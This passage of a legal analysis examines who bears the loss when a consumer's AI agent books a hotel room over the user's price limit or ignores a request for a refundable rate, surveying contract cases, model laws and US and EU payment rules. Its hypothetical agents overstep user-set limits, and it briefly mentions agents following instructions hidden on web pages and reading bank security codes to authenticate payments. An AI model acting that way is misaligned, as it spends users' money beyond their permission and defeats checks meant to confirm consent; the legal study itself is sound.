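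Ordinary hotel bookings involve no such agreement, so § 10(3) refers them to the general law of mistake. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party who alone was mistaken about a basic assumption can avoid the contract if the mistake materially affects the exchange and that party did not bear the risk of it. Enforcement must also be unconscionable, or the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A hotel that sells a room for 460 has no reason to suspect a limit of 400, and a court is unlikely to find the extra 60 unconscionable. A user who chose to let software book unsupervised may also have accepted the risk.

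### Whose knowledge counts: *Quoine v. B2C2*

The law of mistake often depends on what the other side knew, which is hard to establish when both sides use software. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020).

Quoine ran a platform for trading digital currencies such as bitcoin and ether. B2C2 traded there through a program that quoted prices without human involvement. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems cut off the outside price data it used to keep the market supplied with orders. The platform's software calculated that some customers who traded with borrowed funds had too little collateral, and it automatically bought ether for them to close their positions. It bought from B2C2 at about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market price was about 0.04. B2C2's director had set the program to quote this price when it lacked enough market data. B2C2 received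 about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake, since the customers would never knowingly have paid such a price. The court rejected this argument by four judges to one. Because the programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output) and had no knowledge of their own, the majority considered what the programmer knew from the time the program was written until the contract was made. Quoine had to show that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price, and was trying to take advantage of this. The majority found that this was not true of B2C2's director. It also found that the customers were mistaken about how the platform would operate, not about the terms of the contracts.

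Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. He thought any such trader would have recognized at once that something had gone badly wrong.

*Quoine* supports the view that software can bind a buyer at a price no person would have accepted. The buyers in these trades remained bound by their contracts even though the price was 250 times too high. The majority's reasoning would probably do little to help a user whose agent overspends by 15 percent.

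It is unclear how that reasoning would apply to a language model, which can respond differently to the same request. The engineers who trained the model know nothing about the Lisbon trip, and the user who wrote the instruction did not program the model. A court could look to the user's instruction for the buyer's intentions, but *Quoine* doesn't settle whether it should.

The judges' disagreement would matter if a hotel's computer received a message with the user's limits, including "refundable only", and sold a non-refundable rate anyway. The user might lose under the majority's test, because whoever programmed the system knew nothing of this user and knew that many guests willingly buy that rate. Under Mance's test, a reasonable hotel manager who read the message would see the mistake immediately.

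### The seller's chatbot: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned software used by the seller. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

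British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal took Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer a duty of care and failed to make sure the information was accurate, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it.

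People who deploy software can therefore expect difficulty if they try to disown what it does, and this probably applies to buyers too. But the outcome in *Moffatt* did not depend on whether a chatbot had made a contract or exceeded a customer's instructions. An airline also controls its own website, while a consumer usually relies on an agent that another company built. In addition, the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. *Moffatt* would be more useful to a user whose agent booked a room because the hotel's chatbot wrongly described it as refundable.

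No court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on whether a purchase by a consumer's own AI agent binds the consumer. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an AI agent that shops on Amazon for people, but that dispute concerns whether the agent may enter users' accounts against Amazon's wishes.

### UNCITRAL's model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes that countries can adopt or adapt. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). Like UETA, the Model Law treats software as a tool and prevents courts from refusing to enforce a contract merely because no person reviewed it. It expressly covers systems whose output is unpredictable, so it applies to AI agents more readily than the reasoning in *Quoine* does.

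Under Article 7, if the parties agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, for example by accepting a booking platform's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. The guide lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. In the Lisbon case, these factors point mainly to the user, who set the conditions and gets the room, although the agent provider operates the software. An unexpected outcome alone is not a reason to deny attribution.

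Attribution only identifies the person behind an action, however, and UNCITRAL leaves the consequences mostly to other law. An optional provision, Article 8, offers some relief. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- the party who used the system could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it

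A user would have difficulty meeting either condition. The first depends on what someone in the user's position could reasonably have expected, and people who use AI agents may well know that agents make mistakes. During the drafting, delegates described an action as unexpected if the party would have refused the contract or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms. A missing right to cancel might meet that description more easily than an extra 60. The second condition fails in both sample bookings because the hotel does not know the user's limits. If the agent had sent those limits to the hotel, the user could argue that the hotel should have noticed the mismatch.

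The parties can also agree to exclude Article 8. A hotel could put this exclusion in its standard terms, and the user's agent would accept it along with the other terms. Consumer law may block the exclusion, since the model law does not override mandatory consumer protection rules. The model law also preserves any claim the user already has against the agent provider, but does not create a new one.

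### The European Law Institute's rules

The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* go further by covering the design and supply of the assistant as well as the purchase. The institute is a private body that drafts proposals for European law. Its 2023 interim report, *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, already included a principle on parameters that the consumer sets, such as a price limit.

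The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains that Article 6 requires suppliers to build in a way for consumers to confirm a transaction or object to it, or else to let them opt out entirely. Confirmation is close to approval in the sense used here, provided the screen shows the final terms. A right to object protects only consumers who notice the transaction in time, and they may not if it happens while they are asleep.

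Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations, whether through malfunction or overreach. An agent that pays 460 after being told to pay at most 400 seems to meet this test, as does one that ignores a clear request for a refundable room. The European Law Institute describes the test by the assistant's behavior and does not mention what the merchant knew. If courts read it that way, a user could escape a booking that looked normal to the hotel.

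Sophia Tang of Wuhan University pointed out, when the institute presented the rules, that this would be hard on the hotel. She also doubted that treating assistants as tools avoids agency law, since some of the rules make them look like agents. That criticism is fair for Article 22, because freeing users from acts outside their expectations is much like limiting an agent's authority, but it gives less protection to third parties who had no notice of the limit. The rules also address suppliers' liability to third parties, which could shift some of the loss from the hotel to the agent provider. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some obligations in the rules may go too far and discourage innovation.

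Businesses could deal with the question by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the institute has not approved, offers several definitions of an "unexpected outcome". One covers actions outside the contract's stated purposes, another actions the parties could not reasonably expect, and a third departures from the user's limits. Suppose a company books rooms for its staff under a framework agreement with a hotel chain. If the agreement uses the third definition and lets the company set such limits, both sample bookings would count as unexpected. In one version of the terms, the company could then avoid the booking only by promptly notifying the hotel. That version seems fairer to hotels than an open-ended right to object, since a hotel that hears about the problem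 the next morning can usually resell a room for June.

### European consumer law and the order button

Neither set of model rules is law by itself. The UN General Assembly recommended UNCITRAL's text to all states in December 2024, and the European Law Institute's members adopted the institute's rules on 15 April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). In May 2026, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner still expected legislation based on either to take time. *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, describes another model law, meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the one recommended in 2024. A European Commission expert group is also drafting model contract terms that draw on UNCITRAL's work, according to Busch's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*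 (2026).

Busch, a law professor who helped write the institute's rules, finds little specific guidance in EU consumer law on who bears the loss when an agent exceeds a spending limit. Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive could still free some users from their bookings. It requires traders to ensure that consumers who order online explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay, and that the label on any order button makes that obligation clear. If the trader fails to comply, the consumer is not bound.

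The rule applies to hotel bookings. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a guest reserved four rooms through Booking.com by pressing a button labeled "complete booking" in German, and never arrived. The hotel demanded 2,240 euros. The EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count in deciding whether the label is clear enough, and left the German court to decide whether "complete booking" was.

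It is uncertain whether an AI agent can give this acknowledgment for the consumer. If it can't, a European user might not be bound by either sample booking, or even by a booking that the agent made correctly. That would make merchants reluctant to deal with agents at all. There is also no button when an agent sends its order directly to the hotel's computer. Busch suggests clarifying that agents can acknowledge payment obligations, but requiring a human to confirm again above a certain value or for certain kinds of product, which would add staged authority to consumer law. Busch wanted the Digital Fairness Act, a proposal the Commission was preparing in July 2026, to address these gaps.

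### The result for the two bookings

Assume that the user's agent booked through the hotel's website and that the hotel did not know about either condition.

| Rules | Over-budget booking, 460 | Non-refundable booking, 380 |
|---|---|---|
| UETA and E-SIGN, with the American law of mistake | Very probably binding | Very probably binding |
| UNCITRAL's model law, including Article 8 | Binding | Binding |
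| European Law Institute's rules | Probably not binding | Probably not binding if the user clearly asked for a refundable room |
| Current EU consumer law | Uncertain because of the acknowledgment rule | Uncertain because of the acknowledgment rule |

If the agent had sent the hotel both conditions before booking, the user would have a reasonable argument under American mistake law and Article 8. The user's Article 8 case would be stronger for the non-refundable booking, because losing the right to cancel changes the deal more than paying 60 extra.

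Without such a message, an American user has to cancel before the refund deadline to get out of the over-budget booking. If the booking is non-refundable, a user who cancels still owes the hotel 380 and can recover it only if the hotel agrees, the payment rules allow it, or the agent provider has to pay.

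## United States rules on unauthorized payments

An American user whose AI agent makes a bad booking will usually be bound by the contract with the hotel, but may still have a claim against the bank. Federal law limits what people lose when someone else uses their card or account without authority. The contract would remain in force even if the bank refunded the user.

The rules depend on how the agent paid. Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, covers credit cards. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and most other electronic payments from consumers' accounts. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers both and publishes official comments on them. Wire transfers by businesses fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every state has adopted. All three sets of rules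 predate AI agents. For simplicity, the two sample bookings are priced in dollars here.

### Credit cards

Regulation Z defines unauthorized use as use of a credit card by someone other than the cardholder who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and from which the cardholder receives no benefit (§ 1026.12(b), *Special credit card provisions*, 2014). The cardholder then owes at most $50 or the value obtained, whichever is less, according to America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics*. To collect more, the issuer must prove that the use was authorized. Under the card networks' own rules, the cardholder usually owes nothing (Davis Wright Tremaine, *The Next AI Frontier*, 2025), and the issuer can try to pass its loss on to the merchant.

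Because apparent authority counts, a cardholder can be liable for charges that someone else made against clear instructions. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had a credit card for buying fuel for a jet it leased. It let the jet's chief pilot use the card, but said it had limited this to flights that carried its executives. The pilot also charged about $89,000 for charter flights, and the company refused to pay. The federal appeals court in New York held the company liable because the fuel sellers had no reason to distinguish the permitted purchases from the forbidden ones.

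The hotel in the over-budget booking is in much the same position as the fuel sellers because it does not know about the 400 limit. The court in *Towers* did not decide whether lending a card for one purpose always creates apparent authority for others, so a user whose hotel-booking agent bought jewelry might have a better case.

*Towers* applies less clearly if the agent books through a web form, because the hotel then has no belief about anybody's authority. But under an official comment on Regulation Z, the merchant's belief doesn't matter when a cardholder gives a card to another person, such as a relative or coworker. If that person exceeds the authority given, the cardholder is liable unless they have already told the issuer that the person may no longer use the card.

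In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), an assistant at a real estate firm obtained cards by fraud and charged more than $300,000 to the accounts of the firm and its president. The appeals court held that the assistant had no apparent authority at first, but that the firm and its president later let the assistant appear authorized by failing to examine their monthly statements. The $50 limit therefore did not protect them against charges made after they had a reasonable chance to examine the first statements.

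Both cases involved business accounts. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* confirms that the liability rules cover business cards as well as consumer cards, although an issuer that supplies ten or more cards for a company's employees may agree with the company on different terms. Under *Minskoff*, reading the statements matters even if a criminal has taken over a user's AI agent. If a hijacked agent booked a $460 room every month for a year, a user who never looked at the statements might get back the money for only the first room or two.

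### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E initially appears more favorable to consumers. Under § 1005.2(m), as Wolters Kluwer's *Consumer's Liability for Unauthorized Transfers* restates it, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer makes it without *actual* authority and the consumer receives no benefit. An assistant who was told to spend at most 400 has no actual authority to pay 460, regardless of what the hotel believed.

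An exception removes most of this advantage. If the consumer has given someone an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorized until the consumer notifies the bank that they are no longer allowed. An official comment makes the consumer fully liable even when a relative or coworker "exceeds the authority given". If a parent gives a child a debit card for a $20 purchase and the child spends $200, the parent is liable for the whole $200.

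Notifying the bank protects the consumer only from later payments, and it ends the other person's authority completely. Neither the definition nor the comment provides for a notice that caps an assistant's spending at $400. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* recommends a cruder limit, a separate checking account with a limited balance for the agent. If that account held $400 and the bank declined overdrafts, the over-budget booking would fail but the non-refundable one would still go through.

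When a transfer does count as unauthorized, the consumer's loss depends on how quickly the consumer reports it. Section 1005.6 sets three levels:

- at most $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the loss
- at most $500 if the consumer reports it later than that
- no limit on transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorized transfer, if the consumer had still not reported it and a report would have prevented them

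The higher levels matter only if the unauthorized payments continue. Suppose a thief steals a user's debit card details from an AI agent and books a $460 room. The user finds out on Monday and waits a week to report it. The user owes no more than $50 for that booking. If the thief books two more rooms at the same price on Friday, after the two business days have passed, the user owes $500 in total, because $50 plus $920 exceeds the $500 limit. The bank bears the remaining $880.

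A consumer's carelessness does not raise these limits. The CFPB's comments on § 1005.6 give the example of writing a PIN on a debit card, which might be negligent under state law but does not increase the consumer's liability. Debit card users are better protected in this respect than credit card users, whose negligence can create apparent authority under *Minskoff*.

The law also treats a bank as notified, even if the customer hasn't reported anything, once the bank knows of circumstances that make an unauthorized transfer reasonably likely, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. Banks have detected customers' personal AI agents operating in their accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Detecting an agent alone would not count as notice, since the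 customer may have sent it, but signs that a criminal controlled the agent probably would.

### Whether software is a "person"

The exception in Regulation E covers a person who was given access, and the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization. Because an AI agent is neither, a user might argue that the exception doesn't apply and that the bank must refund the over-budget booking.

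The argument may fail under the first half of the same definition, which requires an unauthorized transfer to come from "a person other than the consumer". If the agent is not a person, its payment may not qualify as unauthorized. A court would then probably treat the software as the user's tool, as the statutes on electronic contracts do, and the payment as the user's own. Regulation Z poses the same problem because it also refers to use of the card by a person.

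The user could instead name the agent provider as the person who made the payment, since "person" includes organizations. But the user usually gave that company the card details, so the exception applies again. The argument is stronger if the provider never received them, as might happen if a bank issued a substitute card number that only the agent can use. It is uncertain whether such a number counts as an access device, because Regulation E defines an access device as something the *consumer* can use to make transfers.

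Under another official comment, a transfer is unauthorized if the person who made it obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) raises the possibility that a consumer was fraudulently induced to hand over payment details, on the understanding that the agent would not buy 260 of something. This argument is weak for an honest error, because a provider whose model misreads an instruction has usually not deceived anyone. It is much more convincing when a criminal hides instructions on a web page and the agent follows them, because the user never gave the criminal access to anything.

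Banks have tried to settle liability for AI agents' transactions in their customer terms. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 TechCrunch report on changes at several large American banks. Citi's new terms make customers responsible for what outside AI tools do with their accounts, even if the tool leaks a password or someone hacks it. PNC and Citizens issued similar warnings that week, and JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced such policies the month before. The banks will not reverse transactions that automated assistants initiate, even mistaken ones.

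Terms like Citi's add little when an agent overspends, because the official comment already makes the consumer liable. If a hacker uses the agent to make a transfer and a court finds it unauthorized, the terms should not override the limits on consumer liability in § 1005.6. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers waive their rights under it by agreement, and under Regulation E a contract can lower a consumer's liability but not raise it.

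Customers who use Citi's own AI agents do not take on the added liability. This is consistent with the official comments, under which consumers owe nothing for mistaken transfers by a bank's employees, though software is not an employee. The exemption gives customers a reason to prefer their bank's agent to an independent one. In December 2026, regulators were examining banks' liability policies on AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

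### Business wires

Regulation E, including its $50 limit, does not cover a company that pays by wire. Under § 4A-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a payment order binds the company if the company authorized it or is responsible for it under agency law. An order that meets neither condition can still bind the company if the company and the bank have agreed on a *security procedure*, a way of checking that orders really come from the company, such as passwords, security tokens or calls back to the customer.

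The bank must then show that the procedure was commercially reasonable, that the bank acted in good faith, and that it followed the procedure and any written instruction from the company restricting which orders it may accept. An AI agent that holds the company's password and token would pass most such procedures, because they check who is sending the order but not whether the sender should be paying that much.

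Under § 4A-203, a company can avoid liability for a payment order that passed the security procedure by proving that whoever caused it had never been entrusted with the company's payments and did not get in through a source under the company's control. This exception will rarely help with AI agents, because a company that connects an agent to its account has entrusted the agent with payments, and a thief who takes the agent's password has probably obtained it from a source the company controls.

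The written restriction is more useful. Suppose a company instructs its bank in writing to reject the agent's orders above $400 unless an employee approves them. Few companies would wire $460 to a hotel, but if the agent did and the bank paid without that approval, the security procedure would not make the order binding on the company. Unless the company had otherwise authorized the payment, the bank would have to refund the full $460 with interest. The statute lets a bank refuse restrictions that conflict with its written agreement with the customer, so the company would need to negotiate this one in advance.

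In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a company had to bear a $440,000 loss from a fraudulent wire transfer. The company had declined its bank's offer of a system in which one employee enters each wire and a second approves it, saying that its staff were often alone in the office. Thieves then used malicious software to obtain an employee's credentials and wired the money to Cyprus. A company that lets an AI agent send wires alone, after declining its bank's offer of human approval for large ones, would be in a similar position.

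### The two bookings under the three rules

In each row of this table, the agent had the user's or company's permission to pay for a hotel, and nobody had hacked it.

| The agent paid by | Loss on the over-budget booking if the limit was private | What could have changed the result | Loss in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | $460 | The hotel knew the limit before it charged the card | At most $50, but uncertain |
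| Debit card | $460 | The user had already told the bank that the agent could no longer pay | Probably $0 |
| Business wire | $460 | The bank had agreed to a written limit of $400 and ignored it | $0 |

The loss here is the amount the bank does not have to refund, but a user who gets a room in return is only $60 worse off than planned.

When the limit is private, the loss is the same under all three rules, but whom a user must tell to be protected depends on the payment method. With a credit card, the hotel's knowledge of the limit could defeat apparent authority, but this is uncertain because the comment on lent cards makes an exception only for notice to the issuer and does not address what the merchant knew. With a debit card, telling the hotel does not help under Regulation E, because apparent authority is irrelevant there. With a wire, the user is protected only by a restriction that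 the bank has received and not validly refused.

The requirement that the consumer receive no benefit is another obstacle for card users. A user who sleeps in the $460 room has clearly benefited. It is less clear whether a reservation counts as a benefit before the trip, or whether a court could treat $400 as authorized and only the extra $60 as unauthorized. Neither regulation provides for such a split. A user who cancels before the refund deadline can get the money back without resolving these questions.

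The non-refundable booking is harder to fit into any of these rules. The user allowed a payment of up to $400 to a hotel in Lisbon, and the agent paid one $380, but it disobeyed the user about the cancellation terms. An issuer could therefore argue that it made the kind of payment the user had permitted. The user would have to show that permission to pay depended on those terms.

A written restriction on wires would not help much either, because the bank normally cannot tell from a payment order whether a room is refundable. It could enforce the restriction only if a person approved every hotel payment or if the booking terms came with the order.

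By the time the trip falls through, the user may also have seen the charge on several statements without objecting, which makes it hard to call the charge unauthorized. The user is then better off relying on the rules for disputes over goods and services.

### Who should pay when an agent exceeds its instructions

Bankers and officials discussed this problem in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company that large banks own. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), the panel considered how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to an agent, since banks may see only what the agent spent. A shopping task might also give the agent access to more of an account than the purchase requires.

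An enforcement attorney from New York argued on the panel that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. The proposal is attractive because the present rules leave the loss with the person who handed over the card. That is reasonable when the person chose a relative or coworker and can ask for the money back, but less so when the agent is software. If the provider paid, it would have a reason to add a simple check of the price against the user's spending limit.

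The main difficulty is deciding whether the agent exceeded its instructions. Users give vague instructions, change their minds during a conversation and sometimes regret purchases they asked for. A provider that had to refund every disputed booking would also have to refund those regretted purchases, and would probably charge more or ask users to approve every purchase.

This objection is weak for the over-budget booking, where the provider's records would show a limit of $400 and a payment of $460. It is stronger when someone asks for "something flexible" and the agent books a room that refunds only half the price. Legislators could make providers liable for breaking limits that the user entered in a definite form, such as a maximum price or a ticked box for refundable rooms, while users would still bear the risk for vaguer requests. Under this rule, the provider would owe $60 if the user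 kept the over-budget room, and $380 if the user had ticked the box and had to cancel the non-refundable room.

Regulation E already applies to a few companies that do not hold the consumer's account. Under § 1005.14, a company must itself comply with the regulation if it issues its own card or code for accessing an account at a bank with which it has no agreement. This could cover some agent providers. But they would owe refunds only for unauthorized transfers, so the exception for transfers made by someone the consumer gave access to might again defeat the user's claim.

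American Express has voluntarily gone further by committing to cover erroneous purchases, but only those made by agents registered on its network, The Green Sheet reports. Kiplinger wrote in November 2026 that no other credit card company offered this protection. It may be more useful than the $50 limit because users do not have to prove that a payment was unauthorized in the legal sense.

### Action by Congress, federal agencies and the states

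Neither Congress nor the CFPB appears to have changed the rules on unauthorized payments for AI agents, and Alston & Bird's *Payments Docket* (2026) reported in January that the Trump administration planned to close the CFPB that year. In 2026, federal banking agencies excluded AI agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

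In June, Representative Bill Foster of Illinois asked whether the law was clear enough about payments that go wrong because of an agent, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee also requested views on how current law applies to AI in finance, and the National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, responded in August.

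New York has been more active. In June, Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of the state's financial regulator, said the agency wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI use grows (Pizzolato, 2026, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*). In November, the state's attorney general created a unit to enforce the law against AI developers (PYMNTS, 2026, *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight*). The courts may act sooner than lawmakers. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* cites no ruling yet, but reports that financial services lawyers expect the banks' restrictions and the growing use of agents to lead to litigation over consumer protection law.

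## European rules on consent to a payment

European banks must refund a payment unless the payer consented to it, and a payer who lends someone a card has not necessarily consented to every payment made with it. In the United States, by contrast, someone who gives an assistant a card usually has to pay for whatever the assistant charges to it.

The main law is the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, or PSD2 (*Directive (EU) 2015/2366*). It covers cards, bank transfers and direct debits, and member states apply it through their own statutes. Britain adopted it before leaving the EU and has kept much of it. In this section, the sample bookings are in euros, and "bank" includes any company that issues cards or holds payment accounts.

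### Consent in the agreed form

Under Article 64 of the European Union's payment services directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer has consented to it. The payer normally consents beforehand, but payer and bank may agree that consent can come afterwards, much like ratification in agency law. Consent can cover one payment or a series. If the payer withdraws consent to a series, any later payment in it is unauthorized.

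The payer must consent in the form agreed with the bank, such as entering a PIN or confirming in the bank's app. The law firm Ashurst sees a difficulty for AI agents making card purchases, because a cardholder who tells a merchant or an agent provider that the agent can use the card may not have consented in the form agreed with the card issuer.

Taken strictly, this argument makes every purchase by an agent unauthorized unless the issuer's terms provide for it, even when the agent did exactly what the user wanted. Courts may not apply it so strictly. PSD2's definition of a payment includes payments that someone else starts on the payer's behalf. But the directive has no rule on when that party's consent counts as the payer's, which leaves room for national agency law to decide the question.

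Pinsent Masons, another law firm, suggests that a court or regulator first establish what the user allowed the agent to do, such as spend up to £100, and then check whether each payment stayed within those limits. The over-budget booking fails the second check, and the firm suggests that the company deploying the AI may have to take some responsibility for such failures.

The non-refundable booking is harder to classify, as it is under the American rules. PSD2 defines a payment as a movement of funds "irrespective of any underlying obligations" between payer and payee. This definition supports a bank's argument that the user consented to paying 380, whatever the hotel's cancellation terms.

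Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) warns financial technology companies that they need a better answer to what counts as consent before agents are widely used. Freshfields (2026) considered who is liable if an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. Official guidance was lacking, so the firm looked for an analogy in the treatment of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a transfer. The analogy fits a hijacked agent fairly well, but when an agent simply exceeds the limit, nobody has deceived the user.

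### Limits, proof and refunds

Article 68 of PSD2 lets the payer and the bank agree on a spending limit for a card or another payment instrument. If the user gives the agent a separate card with a limit of 400, the bank can decline the charge of 460 without knowing anything about the trip. But PSD2 does not require banks to offer such limits.

If a user denies having authorized a completed payment, Article 72 requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, a record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove that the user consented.

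Article 73 requires the bank to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the user and reports them to the authorities. The user must notify the bank without undue delay after learning of the payment, and no later than 13 months after the debit.

Under Article 74 of the European Union's directive, a user may have to bear up to 50 euros of the loss from payments made with a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument. If a thief copies a user's card details from an AI agent, the user might owe that much, or nothing if the user could not have noticed the theft. An agent that misreads an instruction has not stolen anything, so the 50-euro share probably doesn't apply to either sample booking.

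A user who broke the security rules intentionally or through gross negligence must bear the whole loss. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard observes that lawmakers designed this regime around human behavior. It is unclear, for instance, how careless it is to give card details to an AI agent. People type card numbers into shopping sites every day, so doing the same in an agent provider's app is hard to call gross negligence. A bank would have a better case against someone who gave the agent an online banking password and access to the text messages containing the bank's security codes.

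Article 80 determines how long the user can stop a payment. A payer generally cannot revoke a payment order after the bank has received it, or a card payment after giving consent to the merchant. An agent that books and pays within seconds therefore leaves the user no time to object. The payer can, however, cancel a transfer scheduled for a later date until the end of the business day before that date. A designer could therefore have the agent schedule the transfer two days ahead and notify the user at once, provided the hotel will hold the room.

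### One amount and one payee

Article 97 of PSD2 requires *strong customer authentication* when a payer starts an electronic payment. The payer must provide at least two of three kinds of evidence: something only the payer knows (such as a password), something only the payer has (such as a registered phone), and a physical feature (such as a fingerprint).

For online payments, the bank must also tie the authentication to a specific amount and payee, which is called *dynamic linking*. The technical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). Article 5, in the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, sets the requirements for dynamic linking. When a user books a room for 380 by card, a typical payment goes like this:

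1. The hotel's payment page sends the amount and the hotel's name to the issuer.
2. The issuer's app shows both to the user.
3. The user confirms with a fingerprint on a registered phone, which supplies two of the three kinds of evidence.
4. The issuer's system generates an authentication code that is valid only for 380 and only for this hotel. The user usually never sees the code.
5. The issuer checks the code against the payment and accepts it only if the amount and payee still match.

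Any change to the amount or payee makes the code invalid, and each code works only once. If an agent got the user's confirmation for a payment of 380 and the hotel then tried to charge 460, the user would have to confirm the new amount.

This works well when a person approves one purchase. A user who reads the screen will see that the over-budget booking costs 460 and can refuse it. But the screen does not have to show the cancellation terms, so the non-refundable booking looks the same as a refundable room at 380. By confirming with the bank, the user therefore approves the payment but not the contract, and the agent provider would have to show the user the hotel's terms separately.

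The bank usually doesn't know those terms or the user's conditions. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, issuers and card networks do not routinely share information about what a consumer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework to give all three access to that information.

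Dynamic linking is poorly suited to an agent that buys later. When the user gives the Lisbon instruction and goes to bed, nobody knows which hotel the agent will choose or what the room will cost. The bank cannot generate a code for "up to 400, at any hotel in Lisbon" because each code must be tied to one amount and one payee.

The rules on card holds offer a partial solution. If the payer agrees to let the bank block an exact sum, Article 5 ties the code to that sum instead of the final price. A user might approve a hold of 400 for one booking site before the agent has picked a room. The hold would not cover a charge of 460. But the agent could book only through that site, and the user couldn't spend the 400 elsewhere in the meantime.

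The agent could also complete the authentication itself, for example by reading the codes the bank sends by text message. This would defeat the purpose of the check, which is to show that the account holder is confirming the payment. It could also allow the bank to argue that the account holder was grossly negligent if something went wrong.

### Payments without a new confirmation

Some payments do not need strong customer authentication each time. An agent might make one of these payments while its user is asleep, but it still requires the user's consent.

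Merchants start some payments themselves, such as when a telephone company charges a customer's card every month for a varying bill. The card industry calls these merchant-initiated transactions. PSD2 does not define them, but Article 97 applies when the *payer* starts a payment, which leaves room for merchants to charge a card under an earlier agreement.

*An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026), written from inside the payments industry, argues that an agent's purchase will not usually qualify as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT). It analyzes the draft Payment Services Regulation, which is to replace much of PSD2. When a customer tells an agent to buy something, the customer triggers the payment, not the merchant. The draft also requires an agreement between the payer and the payee, while the user of an AI agent usually gives permission to the agent. Merchants can mark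 such a payment "other payment" in their messages to issuers, but the label only records how the sender describes the payment and does not make it an MIT.

Berryman thinks a standing mandate to the merchant would still work. The user might complete strong customer authentication at the start and authorize a booking site to charge the card when a suitable room becomes available. Under the draft, the later payments must take place "without any interaction or involvement of the payer", so the site would probably have to choose when to book. This favors a booking site's own software over an independent agent that works for the user.

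The Commission's regulation also contains exemptions, which banks may use but don't have to. None of them fits the Lisbon trip well:

- **Recurring payments.** The payer authenticates the first payment in a series, and the later ones are exempt if they go to the same payee for the same amount. This suits a fixed subscription but not a hotel room whose price changes daily.
- **Trusted payees.** The payer authenticates once to put a payee on a list kept by the bank, and later payments to that payee are exempt. The exemption has no maximum amount, so a charge of 460 from a listed booking site could go through as easily as one of 380. It does not help with a hotel that the user has never heard of.
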